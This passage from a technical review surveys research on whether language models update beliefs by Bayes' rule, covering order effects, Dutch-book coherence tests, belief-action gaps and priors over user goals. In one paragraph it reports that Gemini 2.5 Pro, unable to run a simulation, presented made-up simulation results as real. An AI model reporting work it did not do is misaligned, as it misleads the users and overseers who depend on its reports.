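| Gemini 3 Flash, text evidence | 15% | 21% |

In three of the four rows, ordinary randomness could account for more than half of the changes. A study of order effects that lacks this control can greatly overstate them. Reordering the worked examples in a prompt for school-level mathematics had no reliable effect, perhaps because the model can solve each problem without the examples.

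Taking a majority vote over different orders of the examples helped little. Across 26 tests, accuracy rose from 62.9% with one order to 64.8% with three, but was 64.0% with six. A vote discards the probabilities, so it is cruder than averaging them. But if a model picks the same wrong answer in most orders, neither method will correct it.

The largest effects come from long lists. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The majority label always applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. Depending on the model, accuracy differed by 40 to 100 percentage points between the best and worst of seven orders. These gaps are exaggerated because the best and worst orders were picked after seeing the results, and the figures for the two models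 with the fewest usable answers mean little. But models generally did best when the majority items came first. Order still mattered with only 100 items, and with three alternative prompts, one of which suggested counting in groups.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which suggests that many errors came from considering only the start of the list. Chen and colleagues read 222 of these texts that had led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. A perfect Bayesian who read only those 200 items would also be wrong whenever the minority came first, but would find the right majority about 92% of the time if the items were in random order.

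## Whether models update their stated beliefs by Bayes' rule

There are several ways to get a probability from a language model. Chlon and colleagues give the model a list of tosses and compare the next-token probabilities of the possible outcomes. A researcher can also ask the model to write a number such as 0.7, either immediately or after working it out in text.

Different methods of measuring a model's beliefs can give different answers. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without using the same information in its next-token probabilities. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described a 70/30 split correctly but chose A every time. Researchers often call all of these probabilities "beliefs", but *BASIL* (2025), a test of whether models update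 rationally or just agree with the user, explicitly avoids assuming that a stated probability corresponds to anything inside the model.

### One update and three tests

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and that a test comes back positive for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones. By these estimates, the chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the chance of illness after a positive result is 0.09/0.27, or one third.

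If the model instead gives 0.60 after a positive result, its update is inconsistent with its own prior and likelihood. Checking this requires no medical facts, but comparing the model's answer with the exact posterior does. If only 5% of such patients have the disease, the correct posterior is 0.19, so an answer of one third would be wrong even though it is consistent with the model's own prior and likelihood.

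Another test looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the model announces in advance that it will move to 0.60 after a positive result. A bettor can then make three trades with it:

- Sell it a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the patient is ill, with a refund if the test is negative.
- Buy from it, for 0.09, a ticket that pays 1 if the patient is ill and tests positive.
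- Sell it six tenths of a ticket on a positive test, for 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.162.

| Outcome | Refundable ticket | "Ill and positive" ticket | "Positive" ticket | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test | 0 | −0.090 | +0.162 | +0.072 |
| Positive test, ill | −0.400 | +0.910 | −0.438 | +0.072 |
| Positive test, healthy | +0.600 | −0.090 | −0.438 | +0.072 |

The guaranteed profit disappears only if the refundable ticket costs one third, the price Bayes' rule gives. The Dutch-book experiments on language models are simpler because they compare probabilities for related events at one time, so a model could pass them and still update wrongly when evidence arrives.

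### Updates from a model's own numbers

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare the update a model makes with the one its own likelihoods require. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence *x*,

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

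Under Bayes' rule, when a model sees new evidence, the change in its log-odds between two possibilities should equal the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one possibility than the other. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these two quantities over many cases. In one case, the two possibilities are that the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers took all the probabilities from next-token outputs and made 6,460 such comparisons for each model.

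| Model family | Sizes compared (billions of weights) | Coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

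The coefficient rose steadily with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.91. But the slopes show that every model updated too little. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should shift the odds by a factor of 10 shifts them by a factor of only about 3. The coefficient does not measure this, because a model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

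A coherent model could also score below 1. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author first, and the posterior from a text that gives the preference first. Probability theory doesn't require a model of text to treat these two texts as equally probable. The results also cover only base models with up to about 15 billion weights.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied the coefficient to games played by Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model faces the same opponent for many rounds and has to infer which of two strategies the opponent is using. Here the expected update is calculated from the strategies themselves, so the model's update can be compared with an exact answer. The researchers asked the models for their estimates and also used probes, which are linear maps trained to recover the hidden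 facts of a game from a model's activations.

The probes' estimates were more accurate than the written ones in four of five settings, and in early rounds their updates also followed Bayes' rule more closely. But their coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in a poker variant and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the repeated game, Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small.

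The standard prompt for the repeated game says that players may adapt their strategies, and a Bayesian who took this seriously would also avoid becoming too certain. Changing strategies cannot explain the decay in poker, where an opponent's card stays the same throughout a hand.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), seven models estimated the probability that a patient had diabetes from part of a medical record, then again from the whole record. The researchers compared the second estimate with the one computed by Bayes' rule from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The mean squared difference was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 to 0.25 for the others, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the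 computed one, and even less well than the first estimate.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured the information processing gap, which is how far an update deviates from Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues describe this gap as a KL divergence from the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses. When asked for an update in some ways, models gave nearly Bayesian results, but when asked in other ways, they seemed to use a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation.

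Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models' probabilistic models of the world are wrong. In the disease example, if 60% of patients who test positive are ill, the answer of 0.60 is correct even though it is inconsistent with the stated prior and likelihoods. Bayes' rule gives one third only because the prior or the likelihoods were wrong. The two studies used different tasks and ways of asking, so neither shows whether direct or computed answers are generally more accurate.

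### Comparisons with an exact posterior

A model can miss the exact posterior because its prior is wrong or because it updates incorrectly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute the error mostly to the prior in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave small open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing example flips worked better than describing the bias. Three flips considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although 100 did not make them fully accurate.

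To study the updates, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which heads had a probability of 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. They modelled the predictions with two running counts, α for heads and β for tails, and a discount γ:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad p(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

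Each bracket equals 1 if the latest flip had that result and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian update for a coin with a fixed bias. A γ slightly below 1, which gives older flips less weight, fitted the models better, in some cases almost perfectly.

The discount weakens the conclusion that updates are mostly sound. For a fixed coin, discounting is an error, and its effect does not fade with more data. With γ = 0.94, the two counts never add up to more than about 17, so however many flips the model had seen, it would predict about as well as a Bayesian who had seen 32. A discount of that size would explain Chlon and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-7B after 256 flips. But the coin in this experiment did change, and some discounting is correct when a coin changes.

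Gupta and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models were no better at learning from coin flips, and the largest was often worse. Larger models from the same family did better in the coherence test by Imran and colleagues. The results may differ because the coin experiment measures distance from the right answer, which includes errors in the size of an update. The two tests also use different evidence, and a training corpus contains far more sentences about authors than lists of random flips.

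*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) uses an exact test with a much richer set of hypotheses, all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a very simple computer. In the basic prior, each extra instruction halves a program's weight. Examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs rule out every program that contradicts them, and the remaining programs' weights, rescaled to sum to 1, give the posterior. If the only programs left are two of length 4 that would output "01" next and one of length 5 that would output "11", the total weights are 2/16 and 1/32, so "01" has a probability of 0.8.

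Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but their probabilities were far from the posterior. For 45 of 46 models, always giving "0", "1" and "end" equal probability would have been closer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% correctly and scored 0.33 on a scale where equal probabilities score 0.5 and the exact posterior scores 1.

Ozelim and Zenil told the models that one fixed program had produced the examples but did not describe the computer or the prior, so they warn against reading the gap as irrationality. Most of the divergence in the symbol-by-symbol task came from the "end" symbol. The median model gave it a probability of 0.44 before any output had appeared, when ending was impossible, possibly because of habits learned from chat formatting. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of "0" and "1", 69 of 80 model runs still did worse than the equal-probability predictor.

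On the benchmark, models also lost correct answers they had already found. The examples contain no errors, so each one can only eliminate wrong programs, and the posterior of the right program never falls. A Bayesian can still lose a correct answer temporarily if an example eliminates wrong programs that supported it. The exact Bayesian calculation lost a correct answer once for every nine tasks it solved and always regained it. The models lost one for every two tasks they solved, and 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer after eight examples. A different prior could produce more of these reversals, so the result does not prove that the updates are faulty. But reversals also became more common with post-training, rising in Ministral-3-14B from 9 in the base model to 39 in the instruction-tuned version and 54 in the reasoning version.

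### Dutch books in forecasts

Dutch-book tests need neither a reference prior nor a known outcome, so researchers can apply them to forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee:

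$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\,\big(\mathbf 1[\omega\in E_i]-p_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $E_i$, $b_i$ is the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against), and ω is the range in which the return falls. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either of the two. The last probability should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each separate event and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one gains 0.011 whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by 1.1 percentage points each would remove the profit. In general, the profit equals the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that has to change most.

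The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. Accuracy varied much less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the forecasts less coherent. Randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all of the incoherence.

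Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast on questions about politics, business and technology. They tested three rules with ten scenarios each: an event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to 1, a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%.

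When the questions came in separate chats, models violated the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B had violations in only one of 30 scenarios. Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved.

The rates for separate chats overstate how bad the probabilities are. Any deviation counted as a violation, so Gemma's 15% for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and 80% for no blockade, which sum to 95%, counted the same as a much larger error. The researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, and each test of narrower and broader events compared six probabilities, any two of which could be out of order. At least one pair of descriptions treated as equivalent was not quite equivalent, because a court can block a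 rule temporarily without striking it down.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules but have no persistent representation to keep their answers consistent across separate chats. Within one chat, a model that has written 50% for a Democrat only has to subtract that number from 100%. The low failure rate within a chat shows that models can keep new numbers consistent with ones already in the prompt, which is a weaker ability than drawing every answer from one stable distribution.

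### Whether actions follow stated probabilities

A Dutch book treats each stated probability as a price at which the model would trade, but models' bets often don't match the probabilities they state. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time. Some GPT models bet against their stated probabilities more than half the time, although most models could bet correctly on simple artificial cases such as a fair coin.

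A test like this has to assume what the model's goals are. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid that assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of illness but diagnoses only one group as ill, and that group turns out to be ill more often. The stated 30% must then have left out information that affected the diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues therefore require that, among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action does not help predict who is ill. They also require actions to shift consistently as the stated probability rises. They prove that these two conditions are all that an outside observer can test without knowing the model's goals.

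The researchers tested four models on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition, though mostly by small amounts. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition. Each model's probabilities were much less consistent with one another than with its actions. When the researchers withheld a fact about a patient, a model's estimate often differed from the average of its estimates across the possible values of that fact. A model can therefore act in line with its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are incoherent.

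Sobotka and colleagues found a larger gap between beliefs and actions in games. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action according to the probe's estimate. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Putting the estimates in the prompt changed the models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Tsvilodub and colleagues' flight assistant likewise did not use all the information about the user in its hidden states.

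### What written reasoning changes

Filbry and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning on two tasks. One is Twenty Questions, in which a model identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model keeps a list of candidates and estimates how well each fits all the answers so far. To test whether these estimates are consistent with the model's own likelihoods, the researchers compared its distribution with one calculated by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each answer separately.

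The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known. If a model gives an animal a 0.8 chance of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" and 0.8 to "Does it spend time in water?", the product is 0.64. But the two questions are about nearly the same fact, so the chance of two "yes" answers should be closer to 0.8. Some of the measured error in this task may therefore come from the reference.

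The other task, ProteinWorld, has an exact answer. The researchers invented eight protein classes with made-up names and properties. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each property in each class, and the results of experiments the model chose. The model must state the probability of each class.

Without reasoning, all five models tested did poorly on both tasks. On average, their final probability for the true answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. On Twenty Questions, the weakest models almost never found the animal.

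A smaller example with four proteins shows the kind of error involved. The priors are equal, and an experiment measures one property as −1.466. The property has a mean of −0.784 and a variance of 0.430 in Xylocorein, so the probability density of the measurement is 0.354. In Nebulase the mean is 0.943 and the variance 0.808, which gives 0.012. The densities for the other two are practically zero. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore

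$$\frac{0.354}{0.354+0.012}\approx 0.967$$

Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B assigned a probability of 0.643 to Xylocorein and 0.357 to Nebulase. It was right to rank Xylocorein first and to exclude the other two, but its probabilities were far too close together. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation of each density and assigned 0.967 to Xylocorein and 0.033 to Nebulase.

The full experiments showed the same improvement. With reasoning, the three newer models had almost no error on the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent did. Gemma-4-31B also stayed mostly consistent on Twenty Questions for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing. The models also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens.

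Reasoning was not enough for a harder version in which the properties depend on one another and no formula gives the likelihood. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and correctly proposed a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability from many random samples. It could not run one but reported results as if it had. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that together had a probability of 0.42. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct simulation.

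| Source of the posterior | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reasoning only | 10% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemini, simulation forbidden | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, reasoning and code | 37% | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| Reference calculation | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% |

The zeros are particularly harmful because no later evidence can change them. Gemma-4-31B avoided the invented simulation by recognizing that it could not run code and going straight to approximations.

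Models may improve less at choosing what evidence to collect than at interpreting it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning brings models' inferences closer to people's but leaves a persistent gap in how they gather information. In ProteinWorld, which offered only six experiments to choose from, Gemma-4-31B had no such gap.

### Whether written calculation replaces implicit inference

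Success with written reasoning is weak evidence for the theory that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. The theory concerns next-token predictions, which should average over latent tasks even when the prompt doesn't mention probability. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplies the prior and the distributions, and the model applies Bayes' rule line by line in its written reasoning. A model could learn to do this from statistics textbooks without averaging over latent tasks. Gemma-4-31B also got the four-protein problem wrong when it had to answer immediately, so here the written calculation replaced an inaccurate implicit one.

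These results do not refute the theory either, because a model produces its reasoning through next-token predictions too. If *r* is a reasoning text, the probability of an answer is

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_r p(r\mid\text{prompt})\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt},r)$$

A model that inferred the prompt was a statistics exercise would give high probability to texts that solve it. Gemini's invented simulation could have a similar explanation. Most documents that describe a simulation go on to report its results, so a good predictor of documents would produce results too. Filbry and colleagues did not test this explanation.

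A model that writes out a Bayesian calculation must also supply the hypotheses and the probability of the evidence under each, because Bayes' rule determines neither. In Twenty Questions, the model had to supply the candidate animals and the probabilities of the answers. If such probabilities are wrong, a perfect calculation can do worse than a heuristic, as Chen and colleagues found. An assistant working out what a user wants has the same problem, because the prompt rarely specifies the user's possible goals or how often people with each goal would write that message.

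## Why a coherent estimate of a user's goal can still be wrong

In a coin experiment, the researcher chooses the possible biases, knows the true one and controls how the tosses depend on it. None of this is true when the latent task is a person's goal.

There is no agreed list of possible user goals. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat a user's intent as a hidden variable described in ordinary language. They note that such intents are too numerous to list and may have no trustworthy prior or likelihood. In their system, a language model proposes a handful of candidate intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. They avoid using token probabilities as likelihoods because these are often sensitive to typos and text length.

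Conversation logs also have no label for the user's true goal. They record what users wrote, and users routinely leave out details, for brevity or by accident, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes. One substitute is to ask other people what a message means. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) does this for questions that depend on an unstated alternative. For example, "Why did Anna take the bus?" might mean "instead of the train" or "instead of staying at home". The paper compares people's interpretations with 50 samples from each model. This comparison shows whether a model reads a question as other readers do, but the person who asked it may have meant something else.

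Finally, what people write depends on more than their goal. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns that training text is full of spurious correlations between writing style and intent. If most terse requests in the training data came from people who wanted files deleted, a model may misread a terse user who wants files sorted. The paper's criterion for understanding is that prompts with the same intent should lead to equally good responses. A model that gave every user the same reply could also meet this criterion, so a test must check both that replies change with intent and that they don't change with wording.

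### Perfect updating from a wrong prior

Suppose a user writes "Clean up this folder". Among people who send this request, 70% want temporary files deleted and 30% want the files reorganised. A model starts with probabilities of 95% and 5%. The user then makes a remark that is four times as likely to come from someone who wants reorganisation, such as "I can never find anything in here". With the right prior, the probability of "delete" becomes

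$$\frac{0.7\times 1}{0.7\times 1+0.3\times 4}=\frac{0.7}{1.9}\approx 0.37$$

The model does the same calculation with its own prior and gets 0.95/1.15, or 0.83. Further remarks of equal strength have these effects:

| Remarks so far | "Delete", right prior | "Delete", model's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The model's best guess changes after three remarks, but with the right prior it would change after one. Each remark divides the odds of "delete" by four in both columns, so the model's odds stay about eight times too high.

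Yet the model passes every coherence test. Its probabilities sum to 1, it follows Bayes' rule exactly, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it. It also passes the martingale test. Suppose that 40% of messages from users who want reorganisation contain such a remark, compared with 10% from users who want deletion. The model assigns probability 0.115 to a remark. Its probability of "delete" would be 0.826 after a message with a remark and 0.966 after one without. The weighted average of the two is 0.95, the same as before the message.

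Real users make the remark 19% of the time, which lowers the average only to 0.94. Polson and Zantedeschi call this kind of self-consistency a self-audit, because forecasters who check themselves against their own predictions find nothing to correct. Of every 100 users, 12 want reorganisation and make the remark in their first message, but the model's best guess for all 12 is still "delete".

### How little the error costs in log loss

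Next-token training might be expected to correct such a prior, but the incentive is very small. Let π be the true prior over goals *g*, let ρ be the model's prior, and let *x* be the whole conversation. Write *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. Because the model's likelihoods are correct, they cancel when we compare the joint probabilities of goal and conversation:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(g,x)\,\|\,q(g,x)\big)=\sum_{g,x}\pi(g)\,p(x\mid g)\log\frac{\pi(g)\,p(x\mid g)}{\rho(g)\,p(x\mid g)}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

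The same quantity can be split into a part for the conversation and a part for the goal once the conversation is known:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big)}_{\text{extra log loss on the text}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(g\mid x)\,\|\,q(g\mid x)\big)}_{\text{remaining error about the goal}}$$

Neither part can be negative, so the expected extra log loss on the text is at most the KL divergence between the priors. In the folder example, that is

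$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.95}+0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.05}\approx 0.47\text{ bits}$$

This limit covers the whole conversation, whatever its length, so over 300 tokens it comes to less than 0.002 bits per token. Training favours the right prior only slightly, and "right" here means right for the people who wrote the training text.

The split also shows that the text penalty is smallest when the error about the goal is largest. After one message in the folder example, the text penalty from the wrong prior is 0.03 bits and the error about the goal is 0.43 bits. If later messages reveal the goal, the penalty rises towards 0.47 bits and the error falls towards zero. A model that handles long, explicit conversations well could therefore still have a bad prior for short, vague requests.

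*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) bounds the extra error from estimating *d* unknown numbers with a prior whose mean is wrong. The bound eventually shrinks like 1/*t*² after *t* observations, and it grows with the square of the error in the prior mean. If the prior mean is twice as far off, reaching the same accuracy takes about twice as many observations. The theorem applies only once *t* is at least 4*d*. For a user with eight relevant preferences, that means 32 observations, more than many conversations provide.

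### A calibrated forecast that learns nothing

A program can also fail in the opposite way, by giving "delete" a probability of 70% for every user. It is calibrated on average, because 70% of users do want deletion, and it satisfies the martingale property, because its prediction never changes. But because it learns nothing from users' messages, it still gives 70% for users whose first message contains the remark, when only 37% of them want deletion. The program could even be doing coherent Bayesian inference with the right prior, if its model wrongly treats users' remarks as unrelated to their goals.

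If researchers knew what each user wanted, they could score both predictors on the goal itself. The constant forecast has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits. After one message, the loss is 0.80 bits for the correct posterior and 1.23 for the model with the 95% prior. If every message independently has the same chance of containing the remark, the model's loss falls to 0.95 bits after four messages and 0.87 after five. So for the first four messages, the constant forecast predicts the goal better than a model that updates perfectly from a bad prior, even though the forecast ignores the user.

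That score combines two faults and doesn't show which one a predictor has, so researchers need to test coherence, calibration and responsiveness separately. They can test coherence by comparing a model's probabilities with one another, without any information about real users. To test calibration, they must find out what many users wanted. To test responsiveness, they must check whether each piece of evidence changes the model's probabilities by the right amount. The remark, for example, should divide the odds of "delete" by four. The model with the 95% prior is coherent and responsive but miscalibrated, while the constant forecast fails only on responsiveness.

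Checking calibration separately among users who made the remark would reveal the errors in both predictors. This is practical for a few common remarks, but most conversations are unique, so nobody can collect a group of users who wrote the same thing.

Polson and Zantedeschi similarly prove that a system can meet any one of four statistical criteria while failing any other. Their simplest example of an uninformative guarantee is a prediction set that contains every possible answer and so always includes the truth. An assistant that concluded only that the user wants something done to the folder would likewise always be right.

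### When the true goal is missing

Both predictors at least include the right goals among their hypotheses. Suppose instead that the user wants old files moved to a backup drive, and that 30% of such users' messages contain the remark about not finding anything. If a model's only hypotheses are deletion, where the remark appears in 10% of messages, and reorganisation, where it appears in 40%, reorganisation will fit better. Each message favours reorganisation by 0.19 bits on average, so 50 messages typically multiply its odds by about 700. Even the model that began with 5% on reorganisation then assigns about 97% probability to a goal the user does not have.

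Bayesian theory leads us to expect this. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), existing consistency theorems show that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to it in KL divergence. The paper studies cases where the posterior fails to concentrate this way.

This problem would not show up as poor text prediction. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) proves, under certain assumptions, that the long-run prediction error is limited by how far the best available hypothesis is from the truth. In the backup example, that distance is only 0.03 bits per message, so the model would predict whether the user makes the remark almost as well as possible while being nearly certain of the wrong goal.

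Thinking for longer adds no new evidence from the user, so it does not supply the missing goal either, unless it leads the model to consider new possibilities. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* notes that reasoning models can generate thousands of tokens based on an incorrect interpretation and reinforce the original error.

### Why the order of messages can matter

An exchangeable predictor would treat "Delete the temporary files" followed by "Actually, just sort them" the same as the two messages in reverse. Any sensible reader treats them differently, because the later message corrects the earlier one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this into their version of Bayes' rule, in which the probability of each user message depends on the conversation so far as well as on the intent:

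$$b_t(\theta)\;\propto\; b_{t-1}(\theta)\;\,p(\text{message}_t\mid\text{conversation so far},\theta)$$

Here $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability of intent θ after message *t*. The updating is fully Bayesian even though the messages are not exchangeable.

Users can also change their minds. Suppose the correct prior for "delete" is 0.7, and the user makes one remark that favours reorganisation by 4 to 1 and another that favours deletion by 4 to 1. If the goal is fixed, the remarks cancel in either order and the probability returns to 0.7. If there is instead a one-in-five chance that the user switches goals between the remarks, the probability that the user now wants deletion is 0.74 when the remark for deletion came last and 0.42 when it came first. The order changes the best guess, so a model that ignored it would give the wrong probability.

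Goals that change also complicate the martingale test. With the same chance of switching, the probability that the user wants deletion correctly moves from 0.70 for the current message to 0.62 for the next, even before the user writes it. The martingale property still holds for the goal at a fixed time, such as the tenth message, so a fair test must compare estimates of the goal at that same time.

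The drift and reordering tests are therefore valid only for items whose order carries no information. For an assistant, conversations with different users may be roughly exchangeable, and so may the files in a folder. Shuffling the files probably shouldn't change the assistant's estimate of the user's goal, but shuffling the user's messages may reasonably change it, because their order can carry information.

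The bound on log loss doesn't require the messages to be independent or exchangeable, because its derivation uses the probability of the whole conversation.

### How post-training can shift the prior

A model might begin with the right prior and lose it in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between responses, then adjust the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result has a simple form:

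$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and a larger β allows a larger departure from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. But that evidence comes from the people who rated the responses, not from the user who later makes a request.

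Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if responses express two perspectives, and every response from one earns at least Δ more reward than every response from the other, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward perspective by at least $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Suppose that the base model deletes files for 70% of folder requests, and that 70% of raters prefer deletion. A common type of reward model would set the reward gap to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 2.5, the odds of deletion would rise from 7:3 to about 19:1, or 95%, even if nobody involved believes that 95% of users want deletion.

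If the reward gap is the same in every conversation, it only shifts the prior, and later evidence from the user still changes the odds by the same factor as before. The experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that real post-training can do more damage than shifting the prior.

They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one end at a time. With ordinary supervised training, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. This happened even on topics excluded from training, and even when the model had first leaned the other way. As training continued, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. Two preference-based methods had similar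 effects, which grew as β increased.

A strong prior could explain why a model ignores such instructions, but it explains less well why the models also became worse at recognising which answer matched a described perspective. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone, both recognition and the ability to follow the instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their default. In Bayesian terms, the earlier training seems to have both shifted the prior and damaged the likelihood, which links a perspective to the answers that express it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, which may account for some of the improvement.

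The training was also deliberately one-sided, so the size of these effects does not carry over to commercial assistants. Sorensen and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-tuned models and their base models. Before giving any examples, they compared each model's answer probabilities with target distributions, mostly of human responses. This is close to a direct check of the prior. The instruction-tuned model was further from the target than its base model in 20 of 21 comparisons.

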